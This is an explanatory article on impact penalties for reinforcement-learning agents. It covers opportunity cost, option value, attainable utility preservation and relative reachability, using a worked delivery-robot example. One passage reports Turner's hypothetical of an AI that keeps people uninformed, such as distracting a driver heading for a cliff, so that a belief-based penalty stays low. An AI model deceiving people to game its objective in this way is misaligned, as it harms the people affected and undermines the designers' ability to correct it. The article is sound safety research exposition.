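# Impact penalties for AI agents based on opportunity cost and lost options

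## Opportunity cost, side effects and the penalty on an agent's reward

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes its surroundings. It is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid, such as breaking a vase that stands in the way of a delivery. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the change. One family of penalties counts lost options, so an action has a large impact if it prevents the agent from reaching or achieving many things that it could have before. This is close to what economists call opportunity cost.

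### Opportunity cost

Opportunity cost is the value, to the chooser, of the best alternative given up by a choice. David Henderson gives two examples in the *Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*. In the first, someone who goes to the cinema instead of staying at home with a book pays for the ticket and also forgoes the pleasure of the book. In the second, a student pays $4,000 a year in tuition at a state college, the government adds a subsidy of $8,000, and the student could have earned $20,000 in a job. The year costs $32,000 in total, and the student bears $24,000 of that, mostly in lost wages. Room and board do not count, because the student would have to eat and sleep somewhere anyway.

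Opportunity cost compares a choice with an alternative, and economists disagree about which alternative to use. Writing on Econlib in 2023, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute called the textbook phrase about the best alternative misleading. In his view, the right comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, which may be much worse than the best alternative. Someone who goes to the park thus gives up the nap they would have taken, not the classic novel they might conceivably have written. A reader replied that there is no way to know which of a dozen plausible things would have happened. Designers of impact penalties face the same difficulty, since they have to choose in advance the alternative against which to measure the agent's action.

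In the same exchange, Broughel quoted the economist James Buchanan, who held that the decision-maker alone bears the cost of a choice and cannot shift it to anyone else. On that strict reading, a robot that breaks its owner's vase incurs no opportunity cost unless the robot had some use for the vase. An impact penalty therefore has to extend the concept to losses that the agent's own task gives it no reason to count.

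### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

Most work on impact penalties belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Its standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes this process as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so earlier history doesn't improve predictions once the current state and action are known.

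The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for running the battery flat and needing rescue. The state and reward include nothing else, so a vase in the office would appear in neither.

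A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent's objective is a policy with the highest expected return, the total of the rewards it collects over time. Designers usually make later rewards count for less with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two.

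Two further quantities recur throughout the literature. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the value of a state, V(s), as the expected return from following a given policy from state s onwards. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from performing action a in state s and following the policy after that. Both depend on the policy, and a bad enough policy makes every situation look hopeless. To measure what is possible from a state, one has to replace "follow the policy" with "act optimally", a step that *RL Basics*, a set of course notes hosted at Stanford, writes as a pair of equations:

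V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions a

Q\*(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × expected V\* of the next state

The asterisk marks the optimal versions. The reward in these equations need not be the one the agent is working for. A designer can write down a reward for a quite different goal. The attainable value of that goal is how well an agent could do at it, starting from the current state and acting as well as possible for that goal. A goal used only for this kind of measurement, and not pursued by the agent, is an auxiliary goal. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) builds its penalty from such goals.

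### Why an incomplete reward leads to side effects

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This advice works well for chess but has a drawback for an agent in a furnished room, where much of what people care about is how a task gets done.

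*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. Rewarding an agent for only one aspect of a large environment makes it indifferent to the others, so it can cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny advantage in its task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments for agents, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. It may not be feasible to list and penalize every such side effect.

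Side effects are changes that an agent causes but that its task did not require and its reward does not cover. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) narrowed the term to those that would still occur if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward. More training can help a robot that breaks a vase because it steers badly, but not one that breaks it because the way through the vase is quicker, since that route yields more reward.

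Lindner and colleagues also split the reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task. The first is easier to write because the designer has already thought about the task the agent is being built for. The second would have to cover everything else that might go wrong, including everything that should stay as it is. To get around this, they start from an observation by Shah and others that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If so, a large change is more likely to do harm than good, and a penalty on large changes can roughly approximate the missing part of the reward. The assumption seems reasonable in a tidy office but is plainly wrong in a burning building, so the accuracy of the approximation depends on the surroundings.

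An incomplete reward is not always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues in its analysis of accidental harm that whether an omission matters depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. The box-moving robot, for example, is safe in an empty room. Current AI agents, however, work in environments that contain many things they could disturb. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), agents that write software iterate orders of magnitude faster than people do, and their systematic search exploits whatever the specification left out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when nobody has stated the tacit assumption that a problem should be solved in a conventional way, an AI system is prone to interpret the task in a way no human employee would.

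### A penalty in place of a list

Some irreversible damage is avoidable, and some is necessary for an agent's task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this distinction with two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but the agent can avoid breaking the vase by taking a little longer to reach B.

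A strict prohibition cannot separate these cases. If the designer forbids the agent ever to make its starting situation unreachable, the vase survives but the omelette never gets made, however high the reward for it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore preferred a deduction to a ban, and the general form is simple:

total reward = main reward − λ × impact

The main reward is the reward for the task, with any gaps the designer left in it. Impact is some measure of how far the agent's action has moved things from where they would otherwise be. The penalty weight λ (Krakovna and colleagues write β) sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of impact, and choosing it well is a separate problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still uses this form, choosing an AI agent's actions by a score minus λ times a penalty.

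Suppose that walking round the vase reduces the agent's reward by 1, that making an omelette adds 20, and that a penalty of 5 is subtracted for breaking either the vase or the eggs. The agent walks round the vase because losing 1 is better than losing 5. It breaks the eggs because 20 minus 5 still leaves 15. The agent never establishes that breaking the eggs was necessary and breaking the vase was not. It only compares the reward from each breakage with the penalty. If the omelette added only 3, the agent would leave the eggs alone, and if walking round the vase reduced its reward by 8, it would break the vase. The penalty therefore separates intended effects from side effects only to the extent that the main reward is large for intended effects and small for side effects.

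### The delivery robot

In this invented example, a robot must deliver a parcel. The short route earns a main reward of 10 but breaks a vase. The long route earns 9 and breaks nothing. The robot can also wait, which earns 0. Waiting is the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action, although a real robot would take many steps.

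With only the main reward, the robot takes the short route. Including opportunity cost in the textbook sense does not change this. The short route earns 10, and its opportunity cost is the 9 the robot would have earned on the long route, its best alternative. For the long route, these figures are reversed. The vase does not affect either calculation, because both use only the reward for delivery.

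To account for the vase, the designer picks four auxiliary goals: arranging flowers in the vase, selling the vase, sweeping the room and returning the parcel to the depot. The robot will do none of these. The designer uses them to see how each action changes the robot's ability to do them. The table gives the attainable value of each goal after each action, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Action | Main reward | Arrange flowers in the vase | Sell the vase | Sweep the room | Return the parcel to the depot |
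|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Long route | 9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Short route | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Even after the agent waits, all the values are below 1 because every goal takes some time and discounting makes later rewards worth less. Selling the vase has a lower value than arranging flowers in it because finding a buyer takes longer.

The long route leaves the vase and the floor as they were, so the first three values do not change. The fourth falls from 0.8 to 0.4 because, after a delivery, the robot would have to collect the parcel from the recipient's door before taking it back to the depot. While the robot waits, it still has the parcel on board and could drive straight back. Turner and colleagues give the everyday example of someone who goes hiking and so cannot get to the airport as quickly.

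The robot breaks the vase on the short route, so the values of both goals that need it drop to 0. This fits a remark by Turner and colleagues that breaking a vase interferes with every objective involving vases. The value of sweeping falls only from 0.7 to 0.5, because the robot can still sweep the room but must also clear the shards. The value of the parcel goal is 0.4, the same as after the long route, because the parcel ends up in the same place.

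That last column repeats the omelette case. The robot cannot deliver the parcel and also keep it close at hand for the depot, whichever route it takes. Because this loss is the same on both routes, it gives no reason to prefer one, but it does count against delivering at all. A designer who penalizes the robot for lost options is therefore partly penalizing it for doing its job.

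## How opportunity cost becomes a measure of impact

The delivery robot's opportunity costs are 9 for the short route and 10 for the long one. Neither figure accounts for the vase, so a designer must modify the concept of opportunity cost in several ways to base a penalty on it.

The penalty has to use many goals because the designer doesn't know exactly which goal the reward left out. If they did, they could add it. A single substitute could easily miss the damage. For example, if the vase fell out of the window, the robot could still sweep the room just as well, so the loss for that goal would be zero. A varied set of goals is more likely to include one that depends on whatever the robot destroys.

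Ordinary opportunity cost is the value of an alternative that the chooser gives up by acting. The measure also has to cover what remains possible after the action. A robot that waits gives up a reward of 10, and no choice in the example has a higher opportunity cost, yet the robot can still do everything it could do before. A robot that takes the short route gives up a reward of only 9 but makes two goals permanently unreachable.

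A robot's choices can also impose losses on other people. Economists call such a loss an externality, and their textbook remedy is a tax equal to the damage. An impact penalty resembles this tax, except that the designer has to set it without knowing the damage. The attainable values in the robot's table are only an indirect guide to the damage, because they describe what the robot could do with the vase, not what its owner could do with it.

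### The value of keeping a choice open

Keeping an option open can be valuable even if it is never used. Economists found one reason in the 1970s, when they were considering whether to build on wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined land whose development nobody could undo and whose benefits as wilderness would become clearer with time. They showed that leaving such land alone has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, for a decision-maker who realizes that they may learn more before the final choice. This value exists even for someone who cares only about the average outcome, not about risk.

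Suppose that developing a valley yields 60. The wilderness will prove to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chance, and by next year everyone will know which. Someone who must settle the matter today compares 60 with an average of 50 and develops the valley. Someone who can wait for free will keep the wilderness if it proves to be worth 100, and otherwise develop and collect 60. On average, waiting yields

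½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80

which is 20 more than developing at once.

All of that 20 comes from the chance that the news will change the decision. If the wilderness could only prove to be worth 50 or 0, development would win either way, and waiting would yield 60, the same as building today. There would also be no reason to wait if a developed valley could return to wilderness overnight at no cost. If delay cost 25, waiting would yield only 55, so building today would be better. But waiting can be worthwhile even when the wilderness is unlikely to prove valuable. With a 1 in 10 chance of 100, the wilderness is worth only 10 on average, but waiting still yields 64.

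Protecting nature can be irreversible too. A town that builds a flood barrier to save the valley cannot recover the money if the valley turns out to be worthless. The argument therefore supports whichever choice is easier to correct later, which is not always leaving nature alone.

The vase fits the pattern fairly well. The designer does not know whether the owner treasures it or was about to throw it out. Breaking it is irreversible, so leaving it intact keeps both options open. But in the valley, the same person waits, learns and then chooses, while in the office the robot has to take the detour and the owner makes any later choice about the vase. The valley calculation also needed the amounts and the odds, which a designer who forgot the vase doesn't have.

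### Menus and unknown tastes

People can value options without being able to say what they want them for. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between "opportunity sets", which are menus from which a person will later pick one item. On the usual account, a menu is worth as much as the best item on it. Someone who prefers fish to steak should then be indifferent between a restaurant that serves both and one that serves only fish. Kreps instead assumed that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and he allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. His theorem represents a person with such preferences as someone who is uncertain about their own future tastes:

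value of a menu = the sum, over possible future tastes, of the value of the best item for each taste

Suppose a diner may want either fish or meat tomorrow. If the diner wants fish, fish is worth 10 and steak 4. If the diner wants meat, fish is worth 3 and steak 9. A menu's value is the sum of its best dish's value in each case. A menu with only fish is therefore worth 10 + 3 = 13, one with only steak is worth 4 + 9 = 13, and one with both is worth 10 + 9 = 19. Adding a chicken dish worth 7 in either case would not raise the total, because chicken would never be the best dish, although a menu with only chicken would be worth 7 + 7 = 14.

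Kreps was writing about people choosing for themselves, so applying his formula to robots is an inference from its form. The form does match. Adding up the attainable values of several goals gives

sum over goals g of V\*(s, g), where V\*(s, g) = the largest return for goal g that any policy can achieve from state s

In the menu analogy, tastes correspond to goals and dishes to policies. For the delivery robot, the sum is 2.9 after waiting, 2.5 after the long route and 0.9 after the short route. Breaking the vase rules out the policies that were best for two of the goals.

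Counting every goal equally in these sums is an added assumption. In Kreps's setting, the numbers represent a person's choices between menus. The designer of a penalty has no such choices to work from and must supply the weights. If each vase goal had a tenth of the weight of the other goals, the sums would be 1.64, 1.24 and 0.9. The gap between the two routes would shrink from 1.6 to 0.34, giving the robot much less reason to go round.

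Even a complete record of the owner's choices might not determine the weights. In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) pointed out that standard models of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs. For example, a 50% chance of a craving worth 10 adds 5 to the value of a menu, and so does a 25% chance of a craving worth 20. The weight on selling the vase likewise combines a guess about how likely the owner is to want to sell it with a guess about how much the sale would matter.

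Kreps's model also allows different sets of future tastes to explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained an essentially unique set by widening the range of things people choose between. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer to limit their own options, which Kreps's assumption about larger menus rules out. Someone on a diet may book a restaurant because it has no desserts. A penalty on lost options would count the missing desserts as damage, even though the diner wanted to avoid them.

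According to Dekel and colleagues, Kreps later reinterpreted his model as a model of unforeseen contingencies. Nehring (1999) also linked the preference for flexibility to people expecting contingencies they cannot foresee. A designer who cannot list all the possible side effects is in a similar position, knowing that the list has gaps but not where they are. Keeping many options open is a way to prepare for those gaps.

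### Using up options and gaining them

Alex Turner made opportunity cost part of the design of impact penalties in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). Turner argued that impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals, and that it was a mistake to start from effects on the world, as was usual. The post introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing (the no-op).

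Turner's simplest illustration is a line of four points, A, B, C and D, along which an agent can move to a neighbouring point each turn. If an agent at C is rewarded for being at B, it may go there, but then it can no longer reach D in one move. In this sense, every action commits the agent to some of its possible futures. Some actions reduce what the agent can attain afterwards, which Turner called opportunity cost. Others increase it, as earning money does for a person with almost any plans. He called these instrumentally convergent, meaning that they are useful for so many goals that agents with little else in common would take them. AUP penalizes both kinds of action, though whether it should penalize gains is disputed.

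This use of "opportunity cost" is looser than the one in economics because it covers a loss to any goal, including goals the chooser does not have. Turner's examples contrast small and large effects on other goals. Making one paperclip leaves an agent nearly all its energy for other purposes, while turning the planet into paperclips leaves very little. Improving an algorithm for one narrow task changes the prospects of few other goals, but inventing a powerful general-purpose algorithm improves the prospects of almost every goal.

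The losses can be temporary, and the discount factor γ determines how much a temporary loss counts. Suppose reaching D is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The attainable value of reaching D is then 0.9 from C, one move away, and 0.81 from B, two moves away. With γ at 0.999, the two values are about 0.999 and 0.998, so for a very patient agent the detour reduces attainable value very little. The attainable value of arranging flowers in a broken vase, however, is 0 at any discount factor. Turner later proved that, in a finite world without chance and with γ below 1, opportunity cost of this kind exists exactly when some state offers more than one possible future.

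### "No free attainable utility"

The 2018 post also contains a theorem that Turner called "no free attainable utility". It concerns utility functions, which in his setting assign a score between 0 and 1 to a history of the agent's actions and observations. Write Q(u, a) for the attainable value of utility function u after action a, and ∅ for the no-op. The theorem states that if an action changes the attainable value of the agent's own utility function,

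Q(own, a) ≠ Q(own, ∅)

then there is at least one other utility function u for which

Q(u, a) ≠ Q(u, ∅)

For the proof, suppose that the action raises the attainable value of the agent's own goal. The agent has full control over its actions whether or not it does nothing first, so Turner reasoned that the improvement must come from the agent becoming more likely to observe something its goal scores highly. Any other utility function that scores the same observation highly also gains, and at least one such function exists. For example, when the robot drives towards the recipient's door, it becomes more likely to observe a parcel on the doorstep, which also helps with the goal of photographing parcels on doorsteps. Similar reasoning covers actions that lower the attainable value.

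Turner concluded that an agent whose goal requires it to do something cannot pursue that goal fully and leave every other attainable value unchanged.

This guarantee is weak. Halving every score in the agent's own utility function produces a formally different function whose attainable value changes whenever the original's does, and this near-copy is enough to make the theorem true. The theorem therefore guarantees that an action affects some other goal, but not one that anyone holds. It also does not establish how large the effect is or whether it is harmful.

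The measure can also miss impact when a designer replaces all possible utility functions with a short list. Without the goal of returning the parcel to the depot, the robot's table has three auxiliary goals, and the long route leaves all three at the same values as waiting does. The robot can then deliver the parcel with a measured impact of zero. This does not contradict the theorem, because the goals whose values changed are not on the list.

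The theorem also does not cover actions that make no difference to the agent's own goal. A robot with time to spare might knock a vase off a table without affecting its chances of delivering the parcel. This is plainly a side effect, but it does not meet the theorem's condition.

Turner acknowledged in the post that the result was not enough to show that his measure penalizes every high-impact action. He argued informally that if an action matters greatly whatever one's values are, the reason cannot depend on complicated human preferences. The reason should be fairly simple, so many other utility functions should share it, and the penalty should be substantial. His 2018 formula suits this argument because it gives more weight to utility functions with shorter descriptions. The argument works better for a fire that destroys the building than for the vase, since most goals have nothing to do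 with vases.

Turner has since rejected one premise of the post, that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. In his later view, a reward often does little more than set how strongly each experience changes the agent during training. The theorem still holds because it concerns utility functions, not training, but his later view weakens the assumption that subtracting a penalty from the reward will give the agent a goal of avoiding impact.

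### Impact on particular agents

Unlike the theorem, people do not treat all goals alike. Turner, writing online as TurnTrout (2019), began his series of posts *Reframing Impact* by asking why some things seem like a big deal to us. In *Deducing Impact*, he asked readers to find one sentence explaining the impact of events as different as an asteroid strike and a traffic jam. He gave his own answer in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, which is that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want.

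On this account, impact is always impact on someone. The post *Value Impact* describes imaginary robots that care only about collecting pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian, which they consider worthless, the loss would be total for them and trivial for a human. An asteroid that hits the Earth is a disaster for everyone living there, whatever they value, because dying would stop them from pursuing any goal, including collecting pebbles. Turner called the pebble case value impact and the asteroid case objective impact. A reader objected that another of his examples of objective impact, gaining cash, depends on circumstances that agents happen to share, since cash would be useless on a planet where people trade in pebbles. The objection matters for penalties because a goal that works for measuring impact in one place may not work in another.

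The same account explains why the amount of physical change is a poor measure of impact. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* gave the example of moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri. This would be an enormous physical change, but it would make no difference to someone who could not get to the moon. Another commenter replied that no useful agent would compare complete physical descriptions. It would use a simplified picture of the world that leaves out the air it displaces and includes the people around it. That may be true, but the agent could represent those people as obstacles, so including them does not ensure that it counts their losses.

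Readers also tested the account against cases where intuitions differ. One described a taxi driver who changes all their plans for the next half hour on hearing the passenger's destination, even though one address is no better for them than another. Another imagined a distant planet with joy and suffering in such proportions that destroying it would be morally neutral, and said this would still feel like a big deal. Turner replied that both cases felt to him like learning a fact rather than like an impact. He conceded that he was describing a feeling by pointing at examples and that other minds might differ. The idea had made sense to the 20 or so people he had shown it to, which is thin evidence for a claim about human psychology. When another reader worried that the claim was a tautology, Turner agreed, but argued that almost all earlier writing on impact had failed to say that people want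 an AI to leave them able to get what they want.

Turning the account into a penalty raises a harder problem, because people can be wrong about what they can achieve. If the penalty depended on what they believe they can achieve, an AI could avoid it by keeping them uninformed. Turner gave the example of a driver who is about to realize that the car is heading for a cliff. Realizing this would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve, so an AI with the goal of keeping that estimate high would distract them. He accepted that, for this and related reasons, the formal versions of the theory were not good enough to use directly as an AI's objective. AUP was meant to avoid the problem by penalizing actions that would severely reduce people's power, without requiring the agent to work out what people want.

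Another participant in the same discussion doubted that this was possible. An AI seems to need a detailed understanding of people's values and concepts to know whether an action has a high impact on them, and would otherwise either do nothing or make many mistakes. But if the AI had that understanding, its designer could have it pursue those values directly, and it was unclear what the penalty would add. A second commenter answered that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, while slightly wrong goals in the set used to measure impact might do little harm. Turner agreed, and added that his theory so far described only why people find things impactful, not what to build.

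A contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 discussion thread, accepted that a useful measure might have to draw on human values to some extent. The contributor thought the relevant test was whether designing the measure is easier than teaching an AI human values in general. It might be enough to choose auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of the things people care about, and to rely on generalization for the rest. The vase would then be safe only if some goal in the sample depended on it, or on something the robot could preserve only by preserving the vase too.

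## Which options to count, and whose

To penalize lost options, a designer needs a list of options and a rule for combining the losses into one number. Researchers have proposed several measures, all of which compare the agent's current state, s, with a baseline state, s′. For the delivery robot, s′ is the state after it waits, and s is the state after it takes one of the routes.

### From one state to all of them

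The shortest possible list contains only the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γ^N under any policy

where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state that the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. With γ at 1, delay makes no difference, and R(x; y) is the best available chance of ever getting to y. Unreachability is then

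impact = 1 − R(s; s′)

This penalty measures only how hard it would be to return to the baseline. It cannot exceed 1, and every irreversible action brings it to 1. Breaking one vase therefore incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred, so once a robot has broken one, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

The same problem arises when the task itself is irreversible. If the recipient opens the parcel, the robot cannot restore the baseline after either route. Both routes then have an unreachability of 1, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to go round the vase. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a box that an agent has to push out of its way. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back later, but the agent will then be on the other side and cannot recreate the exact starting arrangement. Unreachability is therefore 1, the same as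 if the agent had pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck.

Their alternative, relative reachability, puts every state on the list:

impact = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state, the agent compares how easily it could get there from the baseline with how easily it can get there now. It counts any reduction and ignores any increase. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so by this measure it has a larger impact than pushing the box to the right.

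Relative reachability assigns a larger impact to breaking many vases than to breaking one, but the impact isn't proportional to the number broken. Suppose a room contains ten vases that the robot can break but not mend, and ignore everything else about the room. Each vase is either whole or broken, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 states, and the robot can reach all of them while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase halves the number of reachable states, so with γ at 1 the impact is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to about 0.999, so the first vase adds slightly more to the impact than the other nine together.

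Another weakness is that the average weights all states equally, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. They also point out that discounted reachability considers only how long the agent would take to reach a state. A state one step away would count as highly reachable even if the agent had to incur a large negative reward to get there.

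### From states to goals

AUP replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, who average the changes, it is

impact = average over auxiliary goals g of |V\*(s′, g) − V\*(s, g)|

where V\*(s, g) is the attainable value of goal g from state s. Turner and colleagues add up the changes and then rescale the total. This affects the appropriate penalty weight, but not which of two actions in the same state has the larger impact.

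Unlike a single state, a goal can cover many states, such as all those with flowers in the vase, or reward something that happens over time, such as keeping the flowers fresh for a week. Goals also let the designer decide how losses add up. With one goal for each of the ten vases, each worth 1 while its vase is whole, breaking one vase has an impact of 0.1 and breaking all ten has an impact of 1. But the designer can only make impact proportional in this way if they thought of the vases.

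Krakovna and colleagues showed that both measures are instances of one general form:

impact = sum over x of w_x × f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

Here x is a source of value, V_x(s) is how much of that value the agent can obtain from state s, w_x is a weight, and f determines how a difference counts toward the penalty. Unreachability also fits this form, because the reachability of the baseline from itself is 1.

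| Measure | Sources of value x | V_x | Weight w_x | f of a difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | The baseline state only | Reachability | 1 | max(d, 0) |
| Relative reachability | Every state | Reachability | 1 ÷ number of states | max(d, 0) |
| AUP | Each auxiliary goal | Attainable value | 1 ÷ number of goals | Size of d, ignoring its sign |

The choice in the last column is separate from the others. A designer could count only losses in AUP, or count gains as well in relative reachability. Suppose f counts only losses and AUP has one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. AUP then becomes relative reachability, provided the agent can collect each reward only once.

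### Why a total can hide a loss

In the general form, the agent calculates a difference for each option and then adds the differences. A seemingly simpler alternative is to total the options first and penalize any fall in the total. Empowerment, which measures an agent's control over future states, would be a natural total. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting state. When each action has only one possible outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about, so an agent that can bring about any of eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits.

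Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample set in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase in its place, which the belt then destroys. The agent has lost the states with the vase and gained states with the sushi. If it can bring about eight states both before and after the swap, its empowerment stays at 3 bits, and a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero. Relative reachability would count the lost states and ignore the new ones. AUP could count both changes if its goals depend on the vase and the sushi.

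Totals of attainable value have the same flaw. The delivery robot's four values add up to 2.9 after waiting and 0.9 after the short route. If the short route also unlocked a storeroom that raised the values of some other goals on the list by a total of 2.0, the totals would match even though the vase was broken. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

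### The delivery robot's penalties

AUP gives the delivery robot's two routes very different penalties. Compared with waiting, the short route lowers the attainable values of arranging flowers, selling the vase, sweeping and returning the parcel by 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The long route affects only the parcel goal, which it lowers by 0.4. The average changes are

short route: (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.5

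long route: (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.1

Every change is a loss, so these figures would be the same if the designer counted only losses. But they depend heavily on the list of goals.

| Auxiliary goals | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The two vase goals only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sweeping and returning the parcel | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Returning the parcel only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

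Without the vase goals, the robot still has some reason to go round, because the shards make sweeping harder. But the difference in penalty between the routes is only a quarter of what it was, so the designer would need a penalty weight four times as large to outweigh the same advantage in main reward. With only the parcel goal, the penalties are equal and no weight can make the long route better than the short one. A very large weight would keep the vase whole only by making the robot wait and never deliver the parcel.

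Adding goals unrelated to the vase also changes the penalties. Suppose the designer adds six goals that neither route affects. The penalties fall to 0.2 and 0.04, and a weight two and a half times as large restores the original balance. If the six extra goals instead resemble returning the parcel, and each loses 0.4 on either route, the penalties become 0.44 and 0.28. The difference is 0.16 in both cases, but a weight large enough to protect the vase takes seven times as much from the reward for a careful delivery in the second case as in the first.

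### Hand-picked, random and weighted goals

A designer who picks the goals by hand can choose ones that relate to the agent's surroundings. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets with factory equipment. The designer then gives it a more ambitious task and uses the values it learned for the earlier goals as the auxiliary set. The agent now incurs a penalty for tampering with vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment. The designer still has to think of vases, but not of every way to ruin one, because one goal can cover many kinds of damage. For example, arranging flowers becomes harder whether the robot breaks the vase, glues it shut or drops it down a lift shaft.

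Random goals remove even that requirement. Turner and colleagues gave every state a random score between 0 and 1 for each goal, and five such goals were enough to prevent the side effect in one small test environment. They suggest this works because the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an action that severely restricts the agent lowers most of them.

A simple calculation suggests that this protection weakens as the environment grows. Suppose an agent is so patient that travel time does not matter, and it can stay in the highest-scoring state. With n reachable states and random scores, the highest score is n ÷ (n + 1) on average. If breaking a vase reduces the reachable states from 4 to 2, the average value of a random goal falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If it reduces them from 1,000 to 500, the value falls only from 0.999 to 0.998, because for almost any random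 goal, one of the remaining 500 states scores nearly as high as the best of the original 1,000. Relative reachability would give an impact of 0.5 in both cases.

Making the agent less patient, by lowering the discount factor γ, makes the penalty depend more on what is close by, including the agent's own position. Turner and colleagues found that with a low γ, the agent was penalized heavily just for moving.

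Weights let the designer use partial knowledge. Suppose the designer suspects that the vase matters and gives each vase goal a weight of 0.4 and each of the other two goals a weight of 0.1. The short route's penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and the long route's falls from 0.1 to 0.04. If the owner instead cares mainly about clean floors, the reverse weights would have been better. They give penalties of 0.38 and 0.16, so the difference between the routes is 0.22 instead of 0.58, and the vase has less protection.

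### The agent's own options as a proxy

These calculations use the robot's own lost options as a proxy for its owner's. Turner and colleagues justify this by treating reward design as a game with many rounds. The designer writes a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designer notices mistakes and corrects the reward. Correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something that the corrected goal requires. The same agent will have to pursue the corrected goal, so the designer needs to preserve its ability to do so. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one.

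Counting the agent's own options is also more practical, because the agent can estimate them from its own experience, whereas estimating other people's requires knowing their abilities. In a shared room, the agent's options and other people's often change together, as when someone breaks a vase that they could all use.

The proxy fails when the agent's abilities differ from those of the people around it. Suppose the delivery robot has no arms but can still sweep and carry parcels. It could never arrange flowers or sell a vase, so both values are already 0 and breaking the vase does not lower them. The short route's penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.15, while the long route's stays at 0.1. The vase is still worth just as much to its owner, but the penalty now protects it almost entirely because breaking it would leave shards on the floor.

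An agent with greater abilities than its owner can cause the opposite problem. A tall robot could put the vase on a shelf three metres up, where the robot can still reach it almost as easily as before. The robot's attainable values would hardly change, but its owner's would fall to nearly zero.

### Using other people's values

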